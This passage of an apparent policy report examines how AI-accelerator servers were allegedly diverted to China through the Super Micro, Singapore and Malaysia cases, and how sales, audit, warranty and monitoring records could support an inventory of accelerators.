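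These duties give an honest seller a strong reason to collect complete paperwork from customers, but a much weaker reason to check whether it is true. Singapore prosecutors have accused people of making false statements to server makers about who would use the servers. If such statements raise no suspicion, the seller can lawfully deliver the servers and keep records that are complete but wrong.

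### What distributors report back

When a server maker sells through a distributor, its customer file may name a company that will never use the server. BIS treats uncertainty about an order's final user as a warning sign in itself, particularly for advanced computing products, whose suppliers would normally know the user.

Distributors also commonly send suppliers regular reports of what they have resold and what is still in stock, because payments depend on the figures. Suppose a distributor has bought 100 servers and sold 40 when the maker cuts the price by $20,000 each. If the contract includes price protection, the maker owes the distributor $1.2 million for the 60 unsold servers, so it will want a stock figure it can check. A maker may also agree to a lower price for a particular project, in which case the distributor claims the difference as a rebate after the resale, with evidence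 of who bought the goods.

A typical resale report gives the part number, quantity, date, price and the buyer's name and location, while a stock report needs little more than part numbers and quantities. A supplier may also ask for serial numbers, which help it spot two claims for the same machine. Private contracts set these requirements. The accounts of listed companies show rebates as sums of money, generally deducted from revenue, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the underlying reports name an end user.

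By default, the buyer in a resale report is the distributor's customer. If that customer is another reseller, the supplier learns nothing about the next sale unless its contract requires more. Suppliers that use BIS's recommended customer form ask a company that intends to resell for the name and address of its next customer, and of the end user if known. But a distributor buying for stock may have no next customer yet. The reseller also promises to pass the export rules on to its own buyers, so the server maker can be fairly sure that later owners have heard of the rules, even without knowing who they are.

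Financial incentives affect the accuracy of these reports. Price protection gives a distributor a reason to overstate its stock, and project discounts give it a reason to name an impressive end user. Suppliers can audit for both, but an invoice to the named customer may be enough to satisfy the finance department, while a treaty inventory would have to establish whether the customer kept the machine.

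Stock reports are still useful because accelerators in a distributor's warehouse are not on any data centre's asset register. A government that surveyed only data centres would miss them.

### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people tied to Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The indictment mentions only an unnamed US manufacturer, but Super Micro has confirmed that the case concerns people associated with it.

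According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025. Its orders and supporting papers presented it as the end user, but prosecutors say the real customers were in China and that the defendants helped Company-1 prepare the false records.

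According to the prosecutors' announcement, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million of US-assembled servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-accelerator server, $510 million would buy roughly 8,000 to 14,000 accelerators, and $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000. On the larger figure, a single false customer file could hide enough hardware for a training run of 10^26 operations.

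As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. According to KEYT's report on the indictment, one auditor received photographs and videos instead of inspecting the servers, while away enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense.

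| Record | What the manufacturer could read in it | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and end-user papers | Company-1 would use the servers | The real customers were in China |
| Data-centre leases | Company-1 had room for the servers | The leases were false |
| August 2025 audit | The servers were in a Company-1 warehouse | The machines on show were replicas |
| Serial-number labels | These were the machines it had sold | The labels were on replicas and their boxes |

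The sales ledger may well have been accurate, so it is not on this list. Company-1 ordered, received and paid for the servers. The manufacturer could have known exactly how many it had sold, to whom and for how much, and still have been wrong about which country they were in.

The false leases should have been the easiest documents to check. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy between 5,000 and 8,300 servers, which need at least 50 megawatts to run. A landlord or a power company could have confirmed whether Company-1 had close to that much power. The warehouse was also a reason for doubt, since few businesses buy hardware this expensive and leave it in boxes. Because the replicas did not work, an auditor would have learned more by choosing one and plugging it in than by reading every label in the building.

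Some of the replicas reappeared when a Commerce Department officer inspected Company-1's purchases in December 2025. Prosecutors say Sun helped prepare them and made false statements to the officer, but surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations.

When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not explain what first made them suspicious, but they described some of their evidence. It included the camera footage and encrypted messages in which, they say, the defendants discussed quantities and destinations in China. Investigators needed evidence from outside the customer file because, according to prosecutors, the people who wanted the sale had shaped much of what was in the file.

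### Super Micro's response and the state of the case

Super Micro says it was a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in a letter to stakeholders (Supermicro, 2026) that the schemes had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team. The company is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

Supermicro's independent directors then investigated with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that they had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and its board adopted all the recommended changes to its export compliance.

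Those findings are narrow. The investigation did not find that the company had "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties or locations. That could be true even if every allegation is true, because the alleged sales went through Company-1. The word "current" also excludes Liaw, who sat on the board until his arrest. The government has not accused Super Micro itself. If it did, the remaining managers' ignorance would not settle whether the company was liable, because under BIS's guidance an employee's knowledge can make a company liable.

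In an earlier review, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor in 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions and also found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls or knew of diversion (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The alleged scheme was already running at the time, but the sample was small, and forged papers would have been hard to detect in a review of paperwork.

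Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). He pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026)). His plea is strong evidence that diversion took place, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. A federal grand jury and the SEC have both subpoenaed Super Micro, so the government is evidently still collecting records.

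### How much further sellers could look

Banks and Warren want licences for sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries to depend on binding end-user commitments that independent auditors can check. The company would automatically lose its licence if a breach were verified. They also argue that if Nvidia cannot detect diversion by customers outside China, nobody should expect it to police the use of chips it ships directly to China.

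Companies in the industry usually reply that they cannot answer for sales they did not make. Gerut reports that AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments have used this argument in a Texas lawsuit brought by Ukrainians over chips found in Russian weapons. The argument has some force for later resales, which a server maker can control no better than Nvidia can. Distributors also have a legitimate reason to keep their buyers' names private, since a supplier that knows the names could sell to those buyers directly.

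The argument is much weaker for the first buyer and the first resale. Sellers of scarce hardware set the terms, so they can ask for the installation address, the right to inspect and notice of any resale. They can refuse to supply a customer that does not agree, just as Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Sellers already reject orders because of their own checks. US authorities accuse three people of using fake end-user documents for supposed buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. One company's compliance controls stopped that purchase, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. A lawyer for one of the three declined to comment, and Gerut could not get a response from the other two.

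That is encouraging, but nobody can work out a success rate from it. Prosecutors hear about only some of the orders that companies refuse and some of the schemes that succeed, and they can't count the schemes nobody has noticed.

In the Super Micro case, Company-1 was a direct customer, so the manufacturer did not need to look further down the supply chain to find the alleged diversion. The manufacturer had the right to inspect and did so, but people with an interest in the sales could influence the inspection. The same worry arises in Taiwan, where prosecutors in August charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026)).

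Sellers could do more about this by taking the power to release a held order away from anyone connected with sales, and by sending auditors whom neither the sales staff nor the customer has chosen. More customer paperwork would do little. The auditors should choose the machines themselves, switch them on and compare the serial numbers with the build list. If 5 per cent of the 1,000 servers in the Malaysian order were missing, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Two engineers could check that many in a few days, which would cost very little compared with a $300 million sale.

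## The Singapore and Malaysia cases

US prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that people inside the seller helped a customer deceive it. Prosecutors in Singapore allege a simpler deception, in which local companies told server makers they would use the machines themselves when the machines were going to somebody else. The servers then went to Malaysia, and Singapore has not said publicly where they went after that.

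Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) points out. Prosecutors have therefore charged the buyers with fraud. They need to show that someone lied to a supplier, but not where the servers ended up, so a trial could end in convictions without producing any locations for an inventory.

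### From the tip to the first charges

*Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the case began with an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were leaving for Malaysia, possibly on the way to somewhere else. K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said the tip did not come from any government. He did not say whether the informant worked for a buyer, a supplier or a freight company.

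Most of the relevant records already existed. The suppliers had the buyers' statements, Singapore's government had export declarations, and the buyers had their own invoices and bank statements. The tip led the police to collect and compare these records. Any suspicions the suppliers had are not public.

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were senior staff at Aperia, a group of technology companies. The third, Li Ming, is accused of lying on behalf of the company Luxuriate Your Life.

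The first charges did not name the suppliers. On 6 March prosecutors identified them as Dell and Super Micro, and charged Wei and Woon with a second count of fraud each. Investigators had by then seized 42 phones and computers (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). They were also asking banks for statements and foreign police for help. Wei's lawyer said it was too early to consider a plea (Lok and Kok, *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*).

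A week later, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million (The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*). At $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight accelerators, that would buy 780 to 1,300 servers, or roughly 6,200 to 10,400 accelerators. But the $390 million could include both the supplier's sale of a server to a Singapore company and that company's resale of it, in which case the number of accelerators might be only about half as large.

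Shanmugam also said that declarations to the government about the servers' ultimate destination, on customs-related documents among others, "may not have been accurate", according to the transcript published by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Customs opened an inquiry under two trade laws, but none of the charges the police have described since then is for a customs offence. A customs offence could be difficult to prove. The servers did go to Malaysia, so a form that gives Malaysia as the destination matches everything an officer in Singapore can see. To show that the form was false, prosecutors would need evidence that the exporter already intended the servers to go further.

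### What the buyers allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus

The fullest account of the alleged lies is the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), published on 1 July. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and the Aperia group's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that the end user of the servers would be one of three group companies (Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech or Aperia Cloud Services (II)). Each of the three people faces eight fraud charges. Aperia International faces five, Aperia Cloud Services (II) two and A-Speed one.

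Prosecutors had first charged Lim in April 2026, over Dell alone. She allegedly conspired with Wei and Woon to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The police did not name Asus in their account until July, 16 months after the raids, so even investigators with seized computers seem to have taken a long time to work out who supplied the machines.

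The charge sheets from March 2025 describe a second assurance, that the goods "would not be transferred to a person other than the authorised ultimate consignee". An end-user statement usually contains both assurances. An inventory needs the first because it names an end user, but that name is useful only as long as the buyer keeps the promise not to transfer the goods.

The police say that Li twice told Super Micro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. The original charge sheet had accused him of saying that the company "would be the end user of the items" (The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025)). The change matters for record-keeping because a leasing company does not normally run the machines it owns. Even if the statement about leasing had been true, Super Micro would still have needed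 the names and addresses of the companies renting the servers from Luxuriate Your Life.

Li also allegedly said he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, which police say he controlled. A know-your-customer check is supposed to discover who controls a company, but company papers may not reveal this. Prosecutors told the court in March 2025 that Li had close links to a nominee shareholder (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf) of a company in the case.

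Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026 (Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). His lawyers, who also represent the three Aperia companies, said their clients would contest every charge. They asked for "the regulatory flux" to be considered and said the deals had to comply with the laws of several countries (Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*). The court set a pre-trial conference for 14 August. No verdict had been publicly reported by early December.

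The lawyers are right that US rules changed often in those years, and a buyer could have been unsure which transfers needed a licence, but this is a weaker answer to the charge that the buyers lied about who would use the servers. A better defence might be that "end user" is ambiguous. A cloud company that runs servers in its own racks and rents them out by the hour could honestly call itself the end user, even though its customers do the computing. The ambiguity would not excuse a company that planned to sell the servers.

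Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore. Shanmugam explained fraud as making false statements to get someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. By that definition, the suppliers are the deceived party.

Each supplier could also see only its own sales. A buyer that tells three makers it will run the servers itself may appear to each maker to have enough space and power for that maker's order, even if it does not have enough for all three. A supplier could ask a customer what else it was buying, but would have to rely on the answer. The makers are competitors and do not normally show each other their order books. A government that collected all three sets of end-user statements could add up the orders and compare the total with the customer's electricity supply.

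### The 917 servers

The newest charges, which prosecutors brought on 13 November 2026, are against two more Singapore companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, and Shi Bingzhe, who had been a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 of the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

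EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) describes these as money-laundering charges. Prosecutors say the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were benefits of Aperia International's alleged fraud. Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global Financial faces 35. Shi faces all 41 for allegedly consenting to the purchases. EconoTimes reports no plea from any of them, and they are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

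The alleged sales are the best evidence so far that the statements to suppliers were false, because a company that sells its servers is not going to use them. One resale would prove little, since a buyer can change its plans after signing an end-user statement. A change of plans would not as easily explain 41 sales in ten months, particularly as Aperia was allegedly still giving suppliers the same assurance in February 2025.

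Each sale should have produced an invoice at Aperia International, a purchase record at the other company and a bank transfer. These records were probably accurate, since both companies would have wanted the quantities and payments to be right. A supplier's file would have listed Aperia as the end user, while Aperia's accounts would have shown that it had sold the machines. Anyone with access to both sets of records could have noticed the difference without a tracking device. The police got access by raiding the premises, and a supplier could get it by including a right to audit resales in its contract.

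If each server held eight accelerators, 917 servers would contain 7,336. If they were H200s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 13 months, on the same assumptions as before. They would draw about 9 megawatts excluding cooling, just below the 10-megawatt level at which US guidance now recommends extra scrutiny of a data centre.

The figure of eight accelerators per server is an assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, puts the value of the purchases at more than $100 million. That is a lower bound from a compliance vendor's news page, so it deserves limited weight. But if the true value is close to $100 million, each server cost about $109,000, far too little for a machine with eight H200s. The servers might have held older or weaker accelerators, or fewer of them.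 With four each, the total would be 3,668 accelerators.

The prosecutors' $390 million divided by 917 is about $425,000 per server, which would fit the assumption of eight very well, but the match is probably a coincidence. The $390 million came up in court 20 months earlier, in a case that also included Li's purchases, and nobody has said that the two figures cover the same machines.

Dell, Super Micro and Asus could quickly look up how many accelerators they had put in each of the 917 servers, and of what type, if they were given the chassis serial numbers. The police may already have that information, but they have announced only the number of servers.

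### What Singapore asked for and did not get

Within a week of the raids, Singapore asked the United States and Malaysia for information. The ministry's statement of 12 November 2026 shows that it had made little progress with one of the suppliers.

The statement mainly concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police had been investigating it since February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. According to the ministry, companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the local market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia.

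To find out, the police had to compare the companies' declarations with records in the countries the servers came from and were going to. They asked for information on Super Micro, which the ministry says gave "limited cooperation", and AsiaOne reports that they wanted to check it against their own findings. On 7 July 2025 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked US authorities to help secure the company's cooperation. They have repeated the request several times to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025, but by November 2026 Singapore had received only limited information or assistance.

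The ministry does not list what it asked for. Super Micro's build lists and shipping records would presumably have been the most useful, because they would give the police serial numbers to pass to Malaysia. The company's emails with its customers would show what the buyers had promised and when. Police can sometimes find the buyer's copies of such emails on seized computers, which may be how prosecutors were able to charge the Aperia executives over statements to Super Micro. But a buyer can delete its copies, and it may never have had a list of the modules inside each server.

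The lack of outside records seems to have affected the outcome. In February 2026 the police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations, citing the limited information they had received (Koh (2026), *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country would keep investigating (AsiaOne (2026), *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*).

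This is only Singapore's account. A company's lawyers may reasonably object to giving a foreign police force customer records without a formal legal order. US authorities may also have had reasons to withhold information, since American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro in March 2026 and would not have wanted to reveal their evidence beforehand.

The two governments were also slow to tell each other whom they were investigating. According to the ministry, Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when US officials inspected the company. Singapore's police had been investigating Megaspeed for four months by then, and had told the Americans in March that they would support any US inquiry into export-controlled servers.

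### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia does not require a permit to import an AI chip. Since July 2025, however, anyone who exports or re-exports a high-performance American AI chip from Malaysia, moves one through the country in transit, or tranships one there (transfers it from one aircraft or ship to another) has needed a permit from the trade ministry under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (Tan, 2026) reports that the ministry restated these rules on 13 November 2026 and said that giving customs false information about such goods was a serious offence.

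The rule suits its purpose, which is to stop chips from reaching China through Malaysia. The ministry's permit files are less useful for counting the chips that stay in Malaysia than the ones that leave, because a company that imports 1,000 servers and keeps them never has to apply for a permit. The files would include 1,000 servers that spend only a few hours at Kuala Lumpur's airport on the way to Tokyo.

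Suppose Malaysia had 50,000 accelerators when the rule took effect. Over the following year, another 100,000 arrived, 10,000 left with permits, and smugglers took out 5,000 without them, leaving 135,000. If the ministry had the opening stock and a record of every arrival as well as the departure permits, it would expect 140,000, and a careful count of the accelerators in data centres would show that 5,000 were missing. With only the permits, it would have no expected total, so even if it counted correctly, it could not tell that any were missing.

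Malaysian customs has import declarations, but an AI server and an ordinary one can have the same tariff code. An import permit that recorded the type and number of accelerators, preferably with serial numbers, would provide much of the missing information, though it would cause some delay for honest data-centre builders.

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences and reports that supply some of the missing arrival data, but those files are in Washington and do not cover earlier years.

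Malaysia is now trying to work out what happened in those years. On 19 November a deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, said the trade ministry and customs were checking whether chips that had entered or passed through the country had left it legally (The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026)). The ministry can use its permit files to confirm lawful departures since July 2025. For everything else, it will have to start from import declarations and importers' own accounts, then physically look for the machines.

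Malaysia has a strong commercial reason to count its chips reliably, because a good count could help it argue that its data centres are really using the chips they import. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers said in November that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. The industry feared tighter American controls.

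### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspecting goods in the airport's free trade zone found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The papers described the servers as electronic components. The shipment needed a permit and was on its way from one Asian country to another, which officials did not name. Customs valued it at 49.5 million ringgit, or $12.2 million according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

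The airport's customs director said the shippers had used the false description and the route through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on exporting the servers to their next destination. Officers called in a Malaysian firm that had arranged the shipment for their inquiries. They suspect the network behind a similar attempt in June, and have linked that network to at least five cases together worth more than 100 million ringgit (AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026)). No prosecution over the October shipment had been publicly reported by early December.

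In June, officers had seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that were listed in the papers as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). Together, the two shipments were worth 102.4 million ringgit. If June's seizure is among the five linked cases, the other three must have been small, unless "more than 100 million" means well above that amount.

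The values of the two shipments suggest that counting servers is a poor way to count accelerators. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, which is consistent with eight recent accelerators per server. The June servers were worth about $181,000 each at the same exchange rate. They may have held fewer or older accelerators, or customs may have valued them differently. If all 102 servers held eight accelerators each, the total would be 816, but the true number could easily be several hundred lower.

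Malaysian customs could read the freight papers, but these did not identify the servers because, according to customs, the description was wrong. A cargo of 30 servers weighs almost four tonnes, which is not suspicious for a shipment of electronic parts. Customs identified the servers by inspecting the shipment. Officials did not say why they chose it, so it is unclear whether they had a tip, noticed something odd in the papers or found the servers by chance.

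Assuming customs still has the seized servers, they also belong in a national inventory. They are in Malaysia, although no data centre there lists them as its property and they may never have been formally imported.

### How far to trust a first buyer

| Record | Who held it | Was it accurate? | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia's end-user statements | Dell, Super Micro and Asus | No, according to prosecutors | An anonymous tip, then raids |
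| Luxuriate Your Life's statement that it would hold and lease the servers | Super Micro | No, according to prosecutors | The same investigation |
| Declarations of the servers' destination | Singapore's government | Possibly not; no customs charges so far | The same investigation, which still lacks records from abroad |
| Records of the sale of 917 servers | Aperia International and the two buyers | Probably | The police investigation |
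| Freight papers in October 2026 | Malaysian customs and the shippers | No, according to customs | An inspection of the cargo |

If the charges are true, buyers gave three large suppliers the same false assurance for about 15 months, and the suppliers kept selling. A first buyer's declaration is therefore weak evidence of where an accelerator is. The buyer can sign it for free, can resell the scarce hardware at a profit, and knows that the supplier wants the sale.

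The declarations were still somewhat useful because they named a real company and gave prosecutors a specific statement to test. Each fraud charge carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison, which should deter some buyers from signing false declarations. For an inventory, inspectors should treat an end-user statement as a lead. They can use it to decide which company to visit and whose resale invoices to request, but should list the accelerators only after someone has found them.

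The cases can't show how often buyers lie. Police investigated these companies because someone suspected them, and honest buyers do not appear in court records. Nobody has published how many end-user statements Dell, Super Micro and Asus received in the same period, so the share that were false can't be calculated.

These cases are even weaker evidence of the total number of accelerators diverted to China. The police's published accounts of the fraud charges do not give a final destination for the servers. The $390 million of transactions and the 917 servers may overlap, so adding them together could count the same machines twice. Some of those servers could also appear in an American case. The Malaysian seizures are easier to count, but they include only the shipments that customs stopped, not the ones that got through. More seizures next year could mean that smuggling had increased or that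 officers had inspected more shipments.

Customs could make a rough estimate of how many shipments contain undeclared AI servers by inspecting a random sample. Suppose 100,000 consignments of electronics pass through the airport in a year, and officers open 1,000 of them. If three contain undeclared AI servers, the best estimate for the year is 300 such consignments, with a plausible range of about 60 to 880. That range is wide, but seizures based on tips cannot provide an estimate of the total, however many there are.

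## Warranty, repair and software contact after delivery

An accelerator can run in a data centre for years without its maker hearing of it again. When a part breaks, or the owner wants software or support, the contact can produce a unit-level record (one tied to a single device, usually by serial number) dated after delivery. In almost every case the owner decides whether to make contact.

| Contact | Typical record | Who keeps it | Location in the record | Can the owner avoid it? |
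|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty registration | Serial number, owner, purchase date | Server maker or Nvidia | Address the owner gives | Usually |
| Warranty return | Serial numbers of the failed part and its replacement, fault | Server maker, sometimes Nvidia | Sender's address, perhaps a reseller's | Yes, by paying for repairs elsewhere |
| Support contract | Server serial numbers, contacts, end date | Server maker or reseller | Site address the owner gives | Yes |
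| On-site service | Date, fault, parts replaced | Server maker or its contractor | Building the technician visited | Yes |
| Software licence | Licence holder, number of GPUs, sometimes serial numbers | Nvidia | Usually a business address | Yes, by using free software |
| Driver or firmware download | File, date, internet address, sometimes an account | Nvidia, server maker or another download site | Rough location at best | Yes, by copying the file |
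| Fleet monitoring | Serial numbers, GPU identifiers, internet address | Nvidia, for the customer | Estimated city and coordinates | Yes, unless Nvidia makes it a condition of supply |

### What the owner has to tell the maker

When an Nvidia module fails, the owner often contacts the server maker rather than Nvidia. A data centre with a dead module in a Dell server, for example, normally asks Dell for a replacement, and Dell settles the cost with Nvidia. Nvidia may get the module back with its serial number and a description of the fault, but it doesn't need the data centre's address. Nvidia deals more directly with owners of its own complete machines, the DGX line.

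Dell files each server's support history under a short code called a Service Tag. Under Dell's support terms, an owner who sells a whole machine can pass on the remaining cover if they follow Dell's transfer procedure. Moving a machine to another country may end the cover or make it more expensive. An honest owner therefore has a reason to report a sale or a move, at least until the cover runs out. However, the Service Tag identifies only the chassis and not the eight accelerators inside it.

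Super Micro's manuals tell customers to take a problem to their distributor first and require a dated receipt or invoice before any warranty service. A second-hand buyer therefore needs the first buyer's paperwork, or help from someone who has it.

That help can make the manufacturer's records less accurate. Suppose a trader in Johor, Malaysia, sells a server to a company in Shenzhen and one of its modules fails. The company posts the module to the trader, who claims a replacement as if the server had never left Malaysia. Super Micro then has a recent record, with a genuine serial number, that wrongly places a working accelerator in Malaysia.

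A repair technician's visit is better evidence of location, because the technician goes to the building and opens the machine. The work order should list an address, a date and the serial numbers of the old and new parts. However, the technician has no reason to look at working servers.

US law also discourages owners of diverted chips from asking the maker for repairs. The export rules forbid anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. A maker that recognises a diverted module must refuse the repair, and it can report the request to investigators.

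### What returns reveal

Meta published unusually detailed failure figures in its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. It trained the largest model on up to 16,384 H100s, the H200's predecessor, and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. At that rate, there would be about 1,490 such failures a year, equal to 9% of the number of accelerators.

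Returns would be lower than that, because some faults clear when an engineer resets the GPU, and one faulty GPU can interrupt training more than once. Meta's H100s were also fairly new and heavily used, so the rate may not apply to an older fleet.

Suppose an honest data centre has 10,000 H200s, 9% of them fail each year, and half of those failures lead to a return. It would send back about 450 modules a year, and about 13% of its original modules would go back at least once during a three-year warranty. Even if every failure led to a return, that share would be only 25%, so the maker would hear nothing about three-quarters of an honest owner's accelerators.

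If the building next door held 10,000 smuggled H200s whose owner never contacted the maker, the maker would still receive about 450 returns a year, the same as if that building were empty. No statistical adjustment can fix this, because the owner is deliberately staying out of the maker's records.

A return shows that a particular module existed and that somebody had it on a particular date. It can also expose a mismatch. If the honest data centre had secretly sold 1,000 of its modules, and their new owners used the warranty at the same rate, about 45 would come back each year. Some might come from an address the maker had never seen. Two claims for the same serial number would suggest that someone had copied a label, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case. Returns can therefore help cross-check a national total, but they work best against careless diverters.

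### Repair without the maker

Owners of restricted chips in China can get them repaired by companies other than the manufacturer. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies there specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, mostly H100s and the older A100s. One Shenzhen firm, which had spent years repairing gaming cards, moved into AI chips in late 2024. It said it was repairing up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month.

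At full capacity, those two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year. If 9% of chips needed a repair each year, that would be enough for a fleet of about 93,000. This figure describes repair capacity and does not estimate how many smuggled chips China has. The firms supplied the monthly figures themselves, and Chinese companies bought many A100s lawfully before the controls began. The H100s are better evidence of diversion, because the United States restricted them before Nvidia was shipping them in volume.

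Nvidia responded that only it and its approved partners could provide the service and support customers need. The repair trade is fairly strong evidence that some owners can do without official support, although it doesn't show how reliable the repaired chips are. Independent repair firms also have trouble getting parts, and may take them from one dead module to repair another.

An inspector would learn more about these accelerators from the repair shops' job records than from Nvidia's warranty files. But the shops are not required to record serial numbers, and their customers have good reason to prefer shops that don't.

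### Drivers, firmware and licences

Every Nvidia accelerator needs a driver, the software that lets the operating system use it. Anyone can download Nvidia's data-centre drivers for free, and an operator can copy one download onto 10,000 servers. The download log would then contain one entry for all of them, which might give the internet address of an office or of a rented server in a third country.

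Firmware, the software stored on the hardware, sometimes involves more contact. Owners often get updates from the server maker, which may require a support account, but a reseller can pass on the file. A machine with old firmware usually keeps working.

Paid software can produce a better record. Nvidia charges per GPU for AI Enterprise, its suite of supported AI software, and some of its H100 and H200 cards come with a subscription that the buyer activates using their serial numbers. Owners who don't want the suite or the support can run the usual open-source AI software without activating anything. Customers can also run Nvidia's licence server inside their own network, so even a licensed GPU doesn't have to contact Nvidia regularly.

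### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, comes closest to a ready-made inventory. Nvidia first described it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to spot overheating, wasted capacity and failing parts. The company also said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

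The owner installs a small program, the agent, on each server and enrols it with a token (a code that links the server to the owner's account). The server should appear in an online list within about five minutes. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, a technical reference for software developers, shows that the list has fields for each server's GPU type and count, GPU serial numbers and UUIDs, public internet address, city, country and coordinates, and the dates it joined and left the list.

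An auditor could use the paired serial numbers and UUIDs to link paper records with electronic ones. Nvidia can also sign an exported list with its cryptographic key, which lets an auditor check that the file came from Nvidia's service and hasn't been changed since. The signature can't show that the owner enrolled every server.

The owner also controls some of the contents. NVIDIA's user documentation, *Inventory*, says that the owner's agent supplies the "compute zone", a label for a group of machines in one place. An owner could label a rack in Shenzhen "Johor 2", though the separate coordinates might contradict the label. NVIDIA's older *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. A treaty body that wanted a longer history would have to save its own copies.

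On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "non-US Neocloud providers", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The records are meant for BIS audits. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners.

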